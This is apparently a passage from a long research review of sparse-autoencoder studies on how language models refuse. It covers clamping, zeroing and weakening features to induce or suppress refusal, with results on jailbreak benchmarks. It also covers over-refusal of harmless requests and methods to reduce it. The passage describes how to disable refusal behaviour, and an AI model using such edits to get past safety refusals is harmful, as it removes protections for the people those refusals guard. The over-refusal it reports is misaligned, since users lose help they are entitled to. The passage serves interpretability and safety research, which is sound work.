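O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in all three of their ability tests and found none, so refusals don't explain the patched model's lower exam scores. The model still answered the questions, but it gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

The damage also depended little on whether a subject was dangerous. With the main feature at 12, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 27.0% in high-school world history and from 89.3% to 41.0% in marketing. The smallest loss was in college mathematics, from 35.0% to 30.0%, but there the unpatched model was already not far above the 25% it would get by guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

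To test whether strengthening safety features reduces accuracy more than strengthening other features, the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy in the same SAE. Accuracy fell as the clamp value rose, sometimes further than with the refusal feature. They conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering. If so, a model doesn't have to become less capable in order to refuse more.

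The control supports that conclusion, but it is a single, unusual feature. In the search over 52 candidates, the philosophy feature changed the model's behaviour more than almost any other, cutting refusals of unsafe prompts to 34%, the lowest rate of all. A feature that disruptive would probably lower exam scores. Running MMLU on a sample of the other candidates would show how much a typical clamp lowers scores, and whether clamping refusal features lowers them more.

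Strongly altering a model's internal computation seems to lower benchmark scores, and not only when it is done with an SAE. Attention steering uses no SAE, but at a similar refusal rate it lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by about as much as the main feature did at 10. The system prompt barely lowered either score, though it raised refusals much less.

The results on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that strengthening a refusal feature by a smaller amount can leave the model's performance almost unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE for this model in the same way and found two refusal features. The table shows results for the feature that reduced performance less.

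| Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Raising the patch value to 1.5 increases refusals on unsafe prompts by 13 points and lowers MMLU by 2.4 points, without lowering GSM8K. Increasing refusals by another seven points lowers MMLU by a further 6.5 points and GSM8K by 21. The main results include only a patch value of 2.5, which makes the trade-off look worse than it has to be.

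They also contain what looks like a copying error. At 2.5, they give the over-refusal rate on XSTest as 60.65%, which is the GSM8K score in the same row. The appendix gives 8.0%, the same as without a patch. So in this model, refusals of safe prompts increased on WildGuard but not on the XSTest questions that only sound dangerous.

### Making models refuse harmless requests on purpose

Over-refusal is a problem for developers, but it is also some of the best evidence that a feature can cause refusal. When a patched model refuses an ordinary request, the refusal has to come from the patch. Refusal of an unsafe prompt is weaker evidence, because the prompt already makes refusal likely and the patch may have added only a little.

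Yeo and colleagues selected features from refusals of harmful prompts, then clamped them while Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B processed harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. This induced refusals, so the features can produce a refusal as well as support one.

The test doesn't isolate any single concept, though, because the patch raises 20 features together, all chosen for closeness to the refusal direction. If each decoder direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the refusal direction, raising all 20 by 1 adds roughly 20 × 0.2 = 4 units of that direction across the layers. Adding the refusal direction by itself is known to make models refuse harmless requests. The 20 features may therefore induce refusal because together they reconstruct that direction, regardless of the concept each represents.

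*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* patches one feature at a time in Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen 3 1.7B and 4B, using SAEs trained on activations from those same models. The researchers chose a feature that was often and strongly active in a single written refusal, then added its decoder direction to the residual stream at every token except the first. Their stated aim was to make the models refuse every request, harmful or not. They scored refusals by phrase matching on WildGuard, XSTest and a mixed set whose harmless prompts come from Alpaca.

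| Model and test set | Safe prompts refused, before | Safe prompts refused, after | Unsafe prompts refused, before | Unsafe prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, XSTest | 4.4% | 9.6% | 59.5% | 76.0% |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 4.3% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| 1.7B, mixed set | 0.9% | 10.6% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| 4B, XSTest | 3.2% | 51.6% | 68.5% | 95.0% |
| 4B, WildGuard | 4.4% | 30.7% | 40.5% | 54.9% |
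| 4B, mixed set | 0.8% | 28.5% | 76.0% | 93.0% |

Refusals rose in every row, including on the everyday requests in the mixed set. But the models still answered most harmless prompts in five of the six cases, so strengthening a single feature fell well short of the researchers' aim.

In the control condition, steering the 4B model with a random feature cut the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe questions from 68.5% to 2.3%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the choice of feature matters, which it does. But a patch that removes nearly all refusals whatever its direction has probably damaged the model's text, and phrase matching doesn't distinguish a broken reply from a compliant one. By comparison, most of the unrelated features that O'Brien and colleagues clamped changed the refusal rate by only a few points. The patches on Qwen 3 may have been strong enough to do serious damage, and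 the main results include no exam scores that would show it. Broken replies rarely contain an apology, so any that occurred under the refusal feature would at least lower its measured refusal rate rather than inflate it.

### Removing support for the harmful answer

All of these patches push the model towards refusing without weakening whatever pushes it towards answering. Ding and colleagues argue that this is why strengthening refusal features often fails on disguised requests. When the wording makes a harmful request look like a normal task, the model has strong support for carrying it out, which a refusal feature has to overcome. Their method, REINS, therefore weakens one group of features and strengthens another.

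For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Run the unpatched model and keep the opening of its answer, up to 32 tokens.
2. Find the features that most support this opening, using the gradient-based score described earlier.
3. Discard the answer and start again, setting those features to zero at every token of the new reply.
4. During the first eight tokens of the reply, also add a fixed amount to a few refusal features, which the researchers selected in advance from sample refusals.

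On their main model, Qwen 3.5 4B, this means zeroing 12 features and strengthening only two.

GUISE, a benchmark built to test the method, has 900 harmful requests across 45 scenarios. In one example, somebody running a crowdfunding campaign for a film asks for help laundering a donor's money through it. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same subject, in this case a question about how film-makers attract support for a campaign. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the prompts and then revised those that failed to draw a harmful answer from Qwen 3.5 4B. The unpatched model's high rate of harmful answers is therefore partly a result of tailoring the prompts to it. The same prompts drew harmful answers only 15.2% of the time from the much larger Qwen 3.5 27B.

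Ding and colleagues selected features and settings on two-thirds of the prompts and tested them on the remaining 300. They sorted every reply into one of four outcomes, which avoids most of the scoring problems in other work on refusal. "Collapse" covers replies that are empty, repetitive, contradictory or otherwise unusable.

| Method | Harmful answer | Coherent refusal | Safe answer without refusing | Collapse |
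|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Zeroing random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| CorrSteer | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

REINS outperformed CorrSteer by a wider margin on refusals than on harmful answers. With REINS, harmful answers fell by 64 points and refusals rose by 60. With CorrSteer, harmful answers fell by 47 points, but only 20 of those points were refusals and another 20 were collapsed replies. Two other language models rejudged the REINS replies and put refusals at 61% and 63%, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

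The comparison methods were at a disadvantage, however. CorrSteer learns from the unpatched model's own refusals, and this model hardly ever refused. On HarmBench, where the model refused more often, CorrSteer reached 66.4% refusals with little collapse. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, every CorrSteer reply collapsed, so it scored zero harmful answers, the best possible result. SAE-SSV trains a steering vector within a small set of SAE features, and Ding and colleagues had to adapt it to refusal.

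The label "Refusal-SAE" is misleading. Ding and colleagues attribute the method to O'Brien and colleagues, who pick features that are active during a refusal and strengthen them. The version Ding and colleagues test instead picks features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts and suppresses them, so its poor result here doesn't show how well a clamped refusal feature would do on GUISE.

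REINS zeroes the features that support the harmful answer and strengthens the refusal features. When Ding and colleagues used only zeroing, harmful answers became rarer, but many of the new replies were safe without being refusals. When they used only strengthening, refusals increased, but many harmful answers remained. Strengthening alone can therefore induce refusal even on these prompts, but it does so much more reliably when combined with zeroing.

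The zeroed features also make some sense. Of the 25 the method chose most often for Qwen 3.5 4B, 23 are most active on text about harmful, manipulative or private matters. In the money-laundering example, it chose features for obtaining drugs and looking up private addresses, neither of which concerns money, and the reply changed from a plan of action to "I cannot assist with". The researchers think such features support harmful assistance in general, but their only evidence is the passages that activate the features.

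The patch also worked well on other harmful requests. On AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the unpatched model gave harmful answers 49% to 57% of the time. With REINS, the rate was below 7% on all three, the model refused more than 70% of requests, and at most 5.6% of its responses collapsed.

### Base models and an instruction-tuned model

Both Qwen 3.5 models in the main experiments are base models. The results show that strengthening features can produce refusals without instruction tuning, presumably because the models' training text contains many refusals. The results are less informative about how refusal works in an assistant. The appendix includes one instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B.

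| Model | Harmful answers | Coherent refusals | Safe answers without refusing | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, base | 90.3% → 26.3% | 3.7% → 63.7% | 5.7% → 7.3% | 0.3% → 2.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, base | 88.7% → 24.8% | 1.7% → 43.9% | 9.7% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 82.0% → 51.7% | 3.0% → 21.3% | 14.7% → 19.0% | 0.3% → 8.0% |

REINS still helped, but it left more than half of Gemma's answers harmful. About a quarter of the improvement came from collapse, compared with about 4% in the larger Qwen model. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower quality to Gemma's small size. That is plausible, since the smaller Qwen model also collapsed more often than the larger one. But Gemma differs from the Qwen models in family and training as well as in size, so a single result can't separate these causes. A larger instruction-tuned model would be a better test.

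### Side effects and gates

REINS also makes the model refuse harmless requests, but less indiscriminately than the clamp on Phi-3 Mini. On the harmless partners of the GUISE prompts, refusals rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. The unpatched Qwen 3.5 4B refused harmful and harmless prompts equally rarely, so changes in the log-odds of refusal are easy to compare. The log-odds rose by 3.8 on harmful prompts and by 2.0 on harmless ones. The patch's effect must therefore also depend on something that differs between the two kinds of prompt.

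That difference may include more than harmfulness. The harmful request in the crowdfunding example is a 64-word first-person story, while its harmless partner is a single 22-word question. Most of the other printed pairs differ in a similar way. A fairer comparison would put a harmless request inside the same story.

The patches also have large side effects on unrelated tasks. When Ding and colleagues applied them to unrelated multiple-choice questions, 26.4% of the answers changed, and accuracy fell by about five points on both of the tests they used. Written answers declined far more. The score on MT-Bench, which rates replies in open-ended conversations out of 10, fell from 7.25 to 3.15. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions, the strict score fell from 41.7% to 21.4%. One likely reason is that the method zeroes features supporting whatever answer the model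 has started, without checking that the answer is harmful. If the request is harmless, this removes support for a good answer.

Both groups therefore tried patching the model only when a prompt seems dangerous. Ding and colleagues built a gate from the same SAE features. They average each feature's activation over the prompt's tokens to get a vector v, and compare it with a vector w, the difference between the averages for harmful and other prompts, keeping only its 256 largest entries:

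gate opens if cos(v, w) ≥ τ

They set the threshold τ so that the gate would open for as many harmful prompts as possible but no more than 10% of the others. On new prompts from the same collections, it opened for 99.3% of the harmful ones and 3.5% of the rest. Adding the gate cut the share of changed multiple-choice answers from 26.4% to 0.1% and brought the MT-Bench score back to 7.22. Over-refusal on the paired harmless prompts fell to 4.7%, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed at 62.7%.

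O'Brien and colleagues used WildGuard, a separate language model that also scored their refusals, as the gate. With the gate in place and the main feature set to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones, and its MMLU score was 66.2%. It refused about ten percentage points fewer unsafe prompts than with constant patching, because the classifier misses some of them. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the gate works, since the classifier's creators also made the test set.

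A gate this accurate weakens the practical case for the patch. If a system returned a fixed refusal whenever Ding and colleagues' gate opened, it would refuse 99.3% of the harmful test prompts instead of 62.7%, without changing any features. The patch would be more useful where the gate's classification is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it on borderline prompts, where a fixed refusal would often be wrong and a weak patch would make refusal more likely without forcing it. Their own test, however, used a binary classifier and the strongest of their clamp values.

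## Evidence that weakening features suppresses refusal

Clamping a feature can make a model refuse, but it may set the feature to a strength that no real prompt produces. Weakening a feature on a harmful prompt is a more direct test of what causes ordinary refusals. If the model then answers, its refusal of that prompt depended at least partly on the feature. Developers could also weaken features to reduce over-refusal, provided the model still refuses harmful requests.

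### Twenty features against one direction

Yeo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 100 harmful prompts each from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. For each prompt, they chose 20 features, multiplied their activations by a negative number, and scored the reply with the HarmBench classifier. They also projected out the refusal direction and treated the result as an upper bound, because they see feature patches as attempts to approximate that edit.

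The combined method, which applies attribution patching to the features closest to the refusal direction, suppressed refusal in both models. Selecting features by closeness alone failed in Gemma, and selecting them by attribution patching alone worked poorly overall. Patching features chosen by their difference in activation could make the generated text incoherent.

The upper bound is not a strict limit. Yeo and colleagues projected out the refusal direction at every layer but patched features only in the layers where they had selected some, which gave the direction an advantage. Three of the four selection methods also use the refusal direction to find features. The comparison shows how well a few features can reproduce the effect of removing that direction, but other features might suppress refusal better.

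The result also depends heavily on patch strength. In a separate test on Gemma, Yeo and colleagues tried five strengths and got jailbreak scores of 29, 55, 68, 75 and 70, from weakest to strongest. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 73% at the first three strengths, then 71% and 69%. The researchers used the middle strength elsewhere. The drop in jailbreak score from 75 to 70 may mean that the strongest patch broke some replies, but it could also be chance.

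Of the seven categories of harm, the patches were least effective at suppressing refusal for adult content and child abuse in both models. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to how extreme these requests are. These refusals may also depend on features outside the selected set, which the researchers acknowledge could be too small.

The next table compares the side effects of the combined method with those of projecting out the direction. Yeo and colleagues measured the loss on the models' own replies to Alpaca instructions and on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text.

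| Model and edit | Loss on own replies | Loss on the Pile | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 0.291 | 2.852 | 62.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, direction removed | 0.337 | 2.944 | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemma, 20 features weakened | 0.310 | 2.891 | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| Llama, none | 0.145 | 1.840 | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama, direction removed | 0.150 | 1.869 | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama, 20 features weakened | 0.224 | 1.960 | 84.2% | 77.6% |

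In Gemma, weakening the features did less damage than removing the direction on all four measures. In Llama, it did more damage on all four. The differences on GSM8K are tiny in both models. Yeo and colleagues say that their method lowered accuracy least, except for Llama on ARC, but attribution patching alone lowered it less in three of the four comparisons. This is only weak evidence in favor of attribution patching, since a patch that has little effect on refusal may also have little effect on anything else.

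Refusal features are barely active on harmless text, so weakening them should have only small side effects there. Tests on harmless text therefore don't show how well the model writes when it answers a harmful prompt, where the patch is largest. The HarmBench classifier partly checks this by rejecting incoherent replies.

Yeo and colleagues chose both the features and the refusal direction using the test prompts. Their results therefore show that weakening a few features can stop the model from refusing those prompts, but not how often a fixed set of features would work on new ones. The comparison between selection methods is still fair because all of them had the same advantage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* at least derives its refusal direction from training prompts and compares the candidates on separate validation prompts.

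### Zeroing features instead of reversing them

Zeroing a feature tests whether refusal depends on it more cleanly than multiplying it by a negative number, which also pushes the model in the opposite direction. Prakash and colleagues zeroed features in the same two models, using 861 harmful prompts.

For each prompt, the researchers started with the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer. In Gemma, they enlarged this pool until setting its features to zero made the model answer, or they reached a limit. In Llama, they used only the smallest pool because the model's replies broke down with larger ones.

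They then tried to discard the features that didn't matter. Let C be the pool, K the features kept so far, and P(A) the probability that the reply starts with "I" when the features in A are zero. For a random block V of five features, the score is:

Δ = |P(C without K) − P(C without K and V)| / P(C without K)

The test keeps one block unchanged and zeroes the rest of the pool. For example, if "I" has a probability of 0.02 with the whole pool zeroed and 0.05 with one block unchanged, then Δ = (0.05 − 0.02)/0.02 = 1.5. A high Δ means the block helps cause refusal, so it is added to K.

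The test becomes harder to pass as K grows, because features in K are no longer zeroed and the probability of "I" tends to rise. Once that probability reaches 0.5, a further increase of 0.03 gives a score of only 0.06. A useful feature could therefore fail because its block was tested late.

Zeroing the final feature sets produced harmful answers to 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Without the patch, Gemma had answered 4 of the 861 prompts and Llama had answered 71. If the 70% includes those 71, the patch changed the outcome for about 62% of the prompts in Llama.

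Prakash and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt. This produced harmful answers to five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so the choice of features clearly matters. However, the main search covered a series of pools and thresholds, which gave it many chances to find a set that worked. A stricter control would allow as many attempts with random features and draw them from those near the refusal direction.

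Another comparison used only the first step of the method that O'Brien and colleagues applied to Phi-3 Mini. This step shortlists features by how many tokens activate them. Zeroing these features succeeded on at most 10% of prompts in Gemma and 7% in Llama. The comparison left out the method's next step, a search that patches each feature.

Gemma's 33% is about half the score that Yeo and colleagues reached with only 20 features per prompt. The two studies used different prompts, but much of the gap probably comes from Yeo and colleagues pushing features below zero. They scored only 29 at their weakest strength, so much of their success may have come from adding an opposing signal rather than only from removing what normally makes the model refuse.

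Llama's higher success rate came with more damage. On the Pile, zeroing the features raised its average loss from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. Since e^0.89 ≈ 2.4, the patched model typically gave the correct next token less than half its former probability. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. Prakash and colleagues call the increases slight, which fits Gemma but not Llama. They don't report the loss with random features zeroed, so the random patches may simply have disrupted the model less.

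### Features that are silent until others are removed

Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts whose refusal they supposedly helped cause. Zeroing an inactive feature does nothing by itself, so Prakash and colleagues dropped these features from the sets and repeated the test. The number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, which shows that many of the successes depended on the inactive features.

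As a simplified example, suppose feature A is active on a harmful prompt and supports refusal. It also suppresses a later-layer feature B, which would support refusal if it were active.

1. Without a patch, A is active, B is silent, and the model refuses.
2. If researchers zero only B, nothing changes.
3. If they zero only A, B becomes active and the model still refuses.
4. If they zero both, the model answers.

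Testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. Prakash and colleagues call this redundancy and link it to the "hydra effect", in which one part of a network takes over when researchers disable another.

The researchers tested the explanation by setting the active features to zero and observing the silent ones. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on special tokens, and about 97% of these did so on the token that marks the start of the text. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the start token had the largest share, at 16%.

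The start token makes the finding harder to interpret because it carries no information about the request, so a feature that becomes active there can't be a second way of recognising that the request is harmful. Zeroing features on this token may instead distort a vector that all later tokens can attend to, and the silent features may be part of that distortion. Researchers could test this by leaving the start token unpatched and checking whether the silent features still affect refusal.

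These features can nevertheless influence refusal, at least in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues clamped them on the start token during harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called it potentially harmful at a low setting, and at a higher one said it was illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced only broken text containing the word "no".

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another interpretation of apparent self-repair. It argues that the opposing components are already connected in the undamaged model, so removing one exposes an existing effect. In the example, A suppresses B whether or not anyone patches the model, so B can activate after A's removal without any special repair process. The paper's evidence comes from attention heads in a task that requires working out which person a sentence refers to, not from refusal.

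Redundancy is inconvenient for researchers but could make models safer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to create it through training. The method finds the model's refusal directions and removes all of them while training continues, which encourages the model to develop a new one. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the known directions, the edit is:

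h ← h − QQᵀh

This extends Arditi and colleagues' projection from one direction to several. After several rounds, removing any one direction should no longer be enough to stop the model from refusing.

### Searching for features that interact

Testing every pair of features for interactions would take too many runs. Prakash and colleagues instead trained a factorization machine, a statistical model often used in recommender systems. It predicts whether a prompt is harmful from the feature activations x:

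y = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

The first sum covers single features, and the second covers pairs. If vᵢ·vⱼ is 2 and the activations are 1 and 3, the pair adds 6 to the prediction. It adds nothing if either feature is inactive. Each feature has its own short vector v, here with 20 numbers, so the model doesn't need a separate weight for every pair. For 10,000 features, the vectors hold 200,000 numbers in total, instead of about 50 million pair weights.

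The researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless prompts from Alpaca, and it labeled 98% of the test prompts correctly. They then looked for features with vectors similar to those of the features they had already found, and zeroed up to 2,000 of these as well.

| Features zeroed | Gemma, harmful answers | Llama, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full set from the first search | 33% | 70% |
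| The same set without its silent features | 12% | 43% |
| The active features plus those from the factorization machine | 31% | 57% |

Zeroing the extra features recovered most of the lost success in Gemma and about half in Llama. But zeroing up to 2,000 of them is a very large edit, and the comparison lacks a control that zeroes the same number of random features instead.

Prakash and colleagues also tried a linear classifier, which has no terms for pairs of features. When they zeroed the features with its largest weights, Llama gave harmful answers to only 101 prompts, and they take this as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But the comparison isn't fair, because they chose the factorization machine's features for their similarity to features that already worked and didn't do the same for the linear classifier. The silent features are better evidence of interaction,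 because they affect refusal only when researchers remove other features.

The added features had different roles in the two models. Zeroing them alone was enough to suppress refusal for 330 of 372 prompts in Llama, but for only eight prompts in Gemma. In Llama, zeroing them also switched off an average of 12% of the active features from the first search and weakened the rest by 81%. This looks more like a chain, in which the added features help activate the others, than like redundancy. In Gemma, zeroing the first set switched off all the added features, so any chain there seems to run in the opposite direction.

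### What the features stand for

Few of the features had labels obviously related to refusal. When Prakash and colleagues grouped the 110 features from the first search in Llama by their Neuronpedia labels, only seven concerned harm, violence or safety, and another seven concerned sexual themes. Another 26 concerned punctuation or programming, and more than half fitted none of the groups. In Gemma, programming was the largest group they identified, followed by legal subjects.

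They also tried to match Llama's features to five categories of unsafe request: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations and copyright violations. They assigned each feature every category whose prompts activated it at all. Three people then reviewed the labels and most strongly activating passages for 70 features, about 40 from the search and the rest chosen at random, and picked the categories that seemed to fit. Even with partial credit, the majority's choices agreed with the activation-based categories only 13.4% of the time.

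Prakash and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE with more specific features would improve agreement. The rule for assigning categories seems a more likely cause of the low agreement. Of the 23 random features in the test that were active on any category, 15 were active on all five. A feature for commas would also meet the condition for all five, but a sensible person would choose "none" for it. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether people can interpret the features. It shows that activity on dangerous requests is poor evidence that a feature represents danger.

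### New prompts and another kind of refusal

Yeo and colleagues also found that harm features selected for one category of harm suppressed refusal in another category much less than the refusal features shared by all seven categories did. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested fixed sets of features on new prompts of the same kind, on a small scale with Gemma 2 9B. They used an SAE trained on the chat model rather than the base model.

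One experiment compared two kinds of request that the model refuses: requests for something harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. For each kind, the experiment used ten prompts to find the features that were most active compared with ordinary questions, then zeroed a few hundred of these features on up to 20 new prompts of the same kind.

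| Features zeroed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Those linked to harmful requests | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Those linked to questions about the model | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Zeroing random features left the refusal rates unchanged. The effects are also selective, which is hard to explain by general damage to the model. They are consistent with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which compares features common to several categories of refusal with features specific to one.

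However, these rates come from matching phrases. When a language model judged the replies, only five of the 20 answers to harmful requests (25%, with a standard error of about ten percentage points) were neither refusals nor evasions. For the questions about the model, the fall from 100% to 35% mostly reflects a change of wording. By the judge's labels, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, evasions rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of the replies were neither.

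The features seem to affect how the model refuses as well as whether it does. When Khindkar and Povarova zeroed harm-related features in a late layer, some refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous. Phrase matching may count such a warning as compliance even though it doesn't help with the harmful request.

The selection method also leaves some doubt about which concepts matter, because the harmful and ordinary prompts differ in subject and style as well as in harmfulness. The harmful prompts included requests about nerve gas and hacking, while the ordinary ones included questions about the speed of light and refrigerators. Of the 15 features that best separated the two sets, only three were directly about harm. Four concerned related subjects, such as biological procedures and security credentials. Zeroing these could make the model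 less sensitive to a request's subject without changing how it decides to refuse.

### Reducing over-refusal

Suppressing refusal is useful if it affects mainly harmless requests. Deng, Nie and colleagues, in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, which they presented at an ICML workshop in 2025, try to do this with one SAE feature. They add individual decoder directions to the model's activations and measure how often it then answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. They sort the features into three groups:

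- "Harmful compliance" features make the model answer more harmful requests.
- "Refusal trigger" features increase over-refusal.
- "Safe compliance" features keep both harmful answers and over-refusal low.

Deng and colleagues report that strengthening a single safe compliance feature reduces over-refusal, preserves both safety and general ability, and works better than earlier dense features. This patch suppresses refusal by strengthening a feature that favours answering, while both Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues weaken features that favour refusing.

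In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal triggers have labels that make sense, including political content, blame and other negative or sensitive subjects. The labels for the compliance features are more surprising. The safe compliance features concern sentence structure, and those that increase harmful compliance include symbols, special characters and non-English text. These labels don't explain why the compliance features would help the model distinguish safe requests from harmful ones.

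A patch that lowers the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every prompt can look selective, because over-refused prompts are often near the boundary between refusing and answering. For example, if a model refuses a borderline harmless request 60% of the time and a plainly harmful one 98% of the time, lowering the log-odds by 1.5 for both reduces those rates to 25% and 92%. Refusal falls by 35 points for the harmless request but only six for the harmful one.

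That would still be a useful result, but the patch would be riskier than it looks, because harmful requests with jailbreak wording are often near the same boundary. If the model refused such a request 60% of the time, the patch would lower that rate to 25% too. Tests of an over-refusal patch therefore need to include disguised harmful requests as well as obvious ones, and compare changes in log-odds. The test prompts should also differ from those used to choose the feature, because when researchers try thousands of features and keep those with the best scores, some will have scored well by luck.

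Bhargav and Zhu report that steering Llama 3 8B improved safety by 18.9% and usefulness by 11.1%, and conclude that well-chosen features can avoid the usual trade-off between the two. But a gain in overall usefulness doesn't show how much over-refusal fell.

Developers can also reduce over-refusal with simpler methods. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, remove a single dense vector, which requires no SAE. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes several other approaches. One fine-tunes a single layer to adjust the activations that trigger unnecessary refusals, and another gives the model example prompts. A third compares the model's output with and without a system prompt, then lowers the probability of refusal tokens. An SAE feature would be worth the extra work if it reduced over-refusal with less loss of safety than these methods, or if its label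 helped developers predict which requests the patch would affect. The labels that Deng and colleagues found, such as sentence structure, don't help developers predict this.

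## What a successful patch shows about the cause of refusal

Suppose researchers strengthen a feature labelled "danger" and the model declines a harmless request. When they weaken the feature, the model answers a harmful one. They might conclude that the model normally refuses dangerous requests because it represents them as dangerous. That conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The patch changed whether the model refused, not just the wording or quality of the reply.
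2. The effect came from this feature, not from the size of the push or from other features that moved with it.
3. The feature stands for danger.
4. The feature has the same effect at the strengths it reaches on ordinary prompts.

### A refusal or only its opening words

A patch can make a reply begin like a refusal without turning it into one. Kazei (2026) found this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* by asking Qwen 3 1.7B factual questions. When the model declines one, it does so because it lacks the answer, not because the request is harmful. Of 784 questions, it answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined the other 147, nearly always with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

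Kazei trained a classifier on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. Kazei then added the resulting direction once, after the last layer, on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly.

| Size of the push, relative to the activation's length | Replies that opened like a refusal | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
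| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Most of the patched replies began with words like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When Kazei forced the model to start with a refusal's opening words, without changing any activations, about a third of the replies became refusals, as with patching. Patching therefore seems to do little except choose the first word, although 30 questions are too few to show that the two methods are equivalent.

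The gap is probably smaller for harmful requests, because "I cannot" more strongly commits a model to refusing than "As of" does. But Yeo and colleagues and LOCA both score features by their effect on the first token, so the same check would be useful there. If forcing the model to begin with "I cannot" produces as many refusals as a patch does, the patch may only be changing the opening words. A patch that produces more refusals than that must also work in some other way.

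### What the size of a push can do by itself

A large enough push after the last layer decides the next word whatever the prompt was. Before a model converts its final vector into token scores, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Leaving out some learned weights, and writing n for the number of entries, a patch of strength δ along a unit-length direction d gives:

rescaled vector = √n × (h + δd) / ‖h + δd‖

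As δ grows, this approaches √n × d, and the original activation h has less and less effect. In Kazei's experiment, h had an average length of about 1,640. If d is perpendicular to h, adding 3,000 units of d produces a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to d. The model then outputs more or less whatever word d promotes.

A strong patch at an earlier layer has no such fixed result, but it can give the later layers an activation unlike any that real text produces. The model may then refuse, or fail to refuse, as a side effect of disrupting the model's computation. Researchers can use several controls to check for this.

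| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same size | Any push this large would change the reply | The feature works only because it overlaps with the refusal direction |
| Other features equally close to the refusal direction | That overlap explains the effect | The feature means something other than its label |
| Values copied from real prompts | The feature never reaches this strength by itself | The patched combination of features never occurs in real text |
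| Forcing the opening words | The patch only selects those words | The patch changes the topic or tone, and refusal follows from that |

Random directions usually have much less effect than the chosen ones. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) repeated the experiment of Arditi and colleagues on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal of harmful requests, while removing a random direction did not. In Kazei's experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a push of 0.3 times the activation's length turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. At 0.9 times the length, the chosen direction turned 40% into refusals and random directions up to 20%, so the comparison is less clear for larger pushes. On Qwen, one random direction removed some refusals by itself once it was longer than the activation.

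The random-direction control is easier to pass than it seems, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses and so has little effect on later layers. Patching other features that are equally close to the refusal direction is a harder test.

### Strengths that real prompts produce

A feature might cause refusal at an activation strength that no real prompt produces. Kazei's study contains a good example because it reports both the patch's strength and the feature's usual activation.

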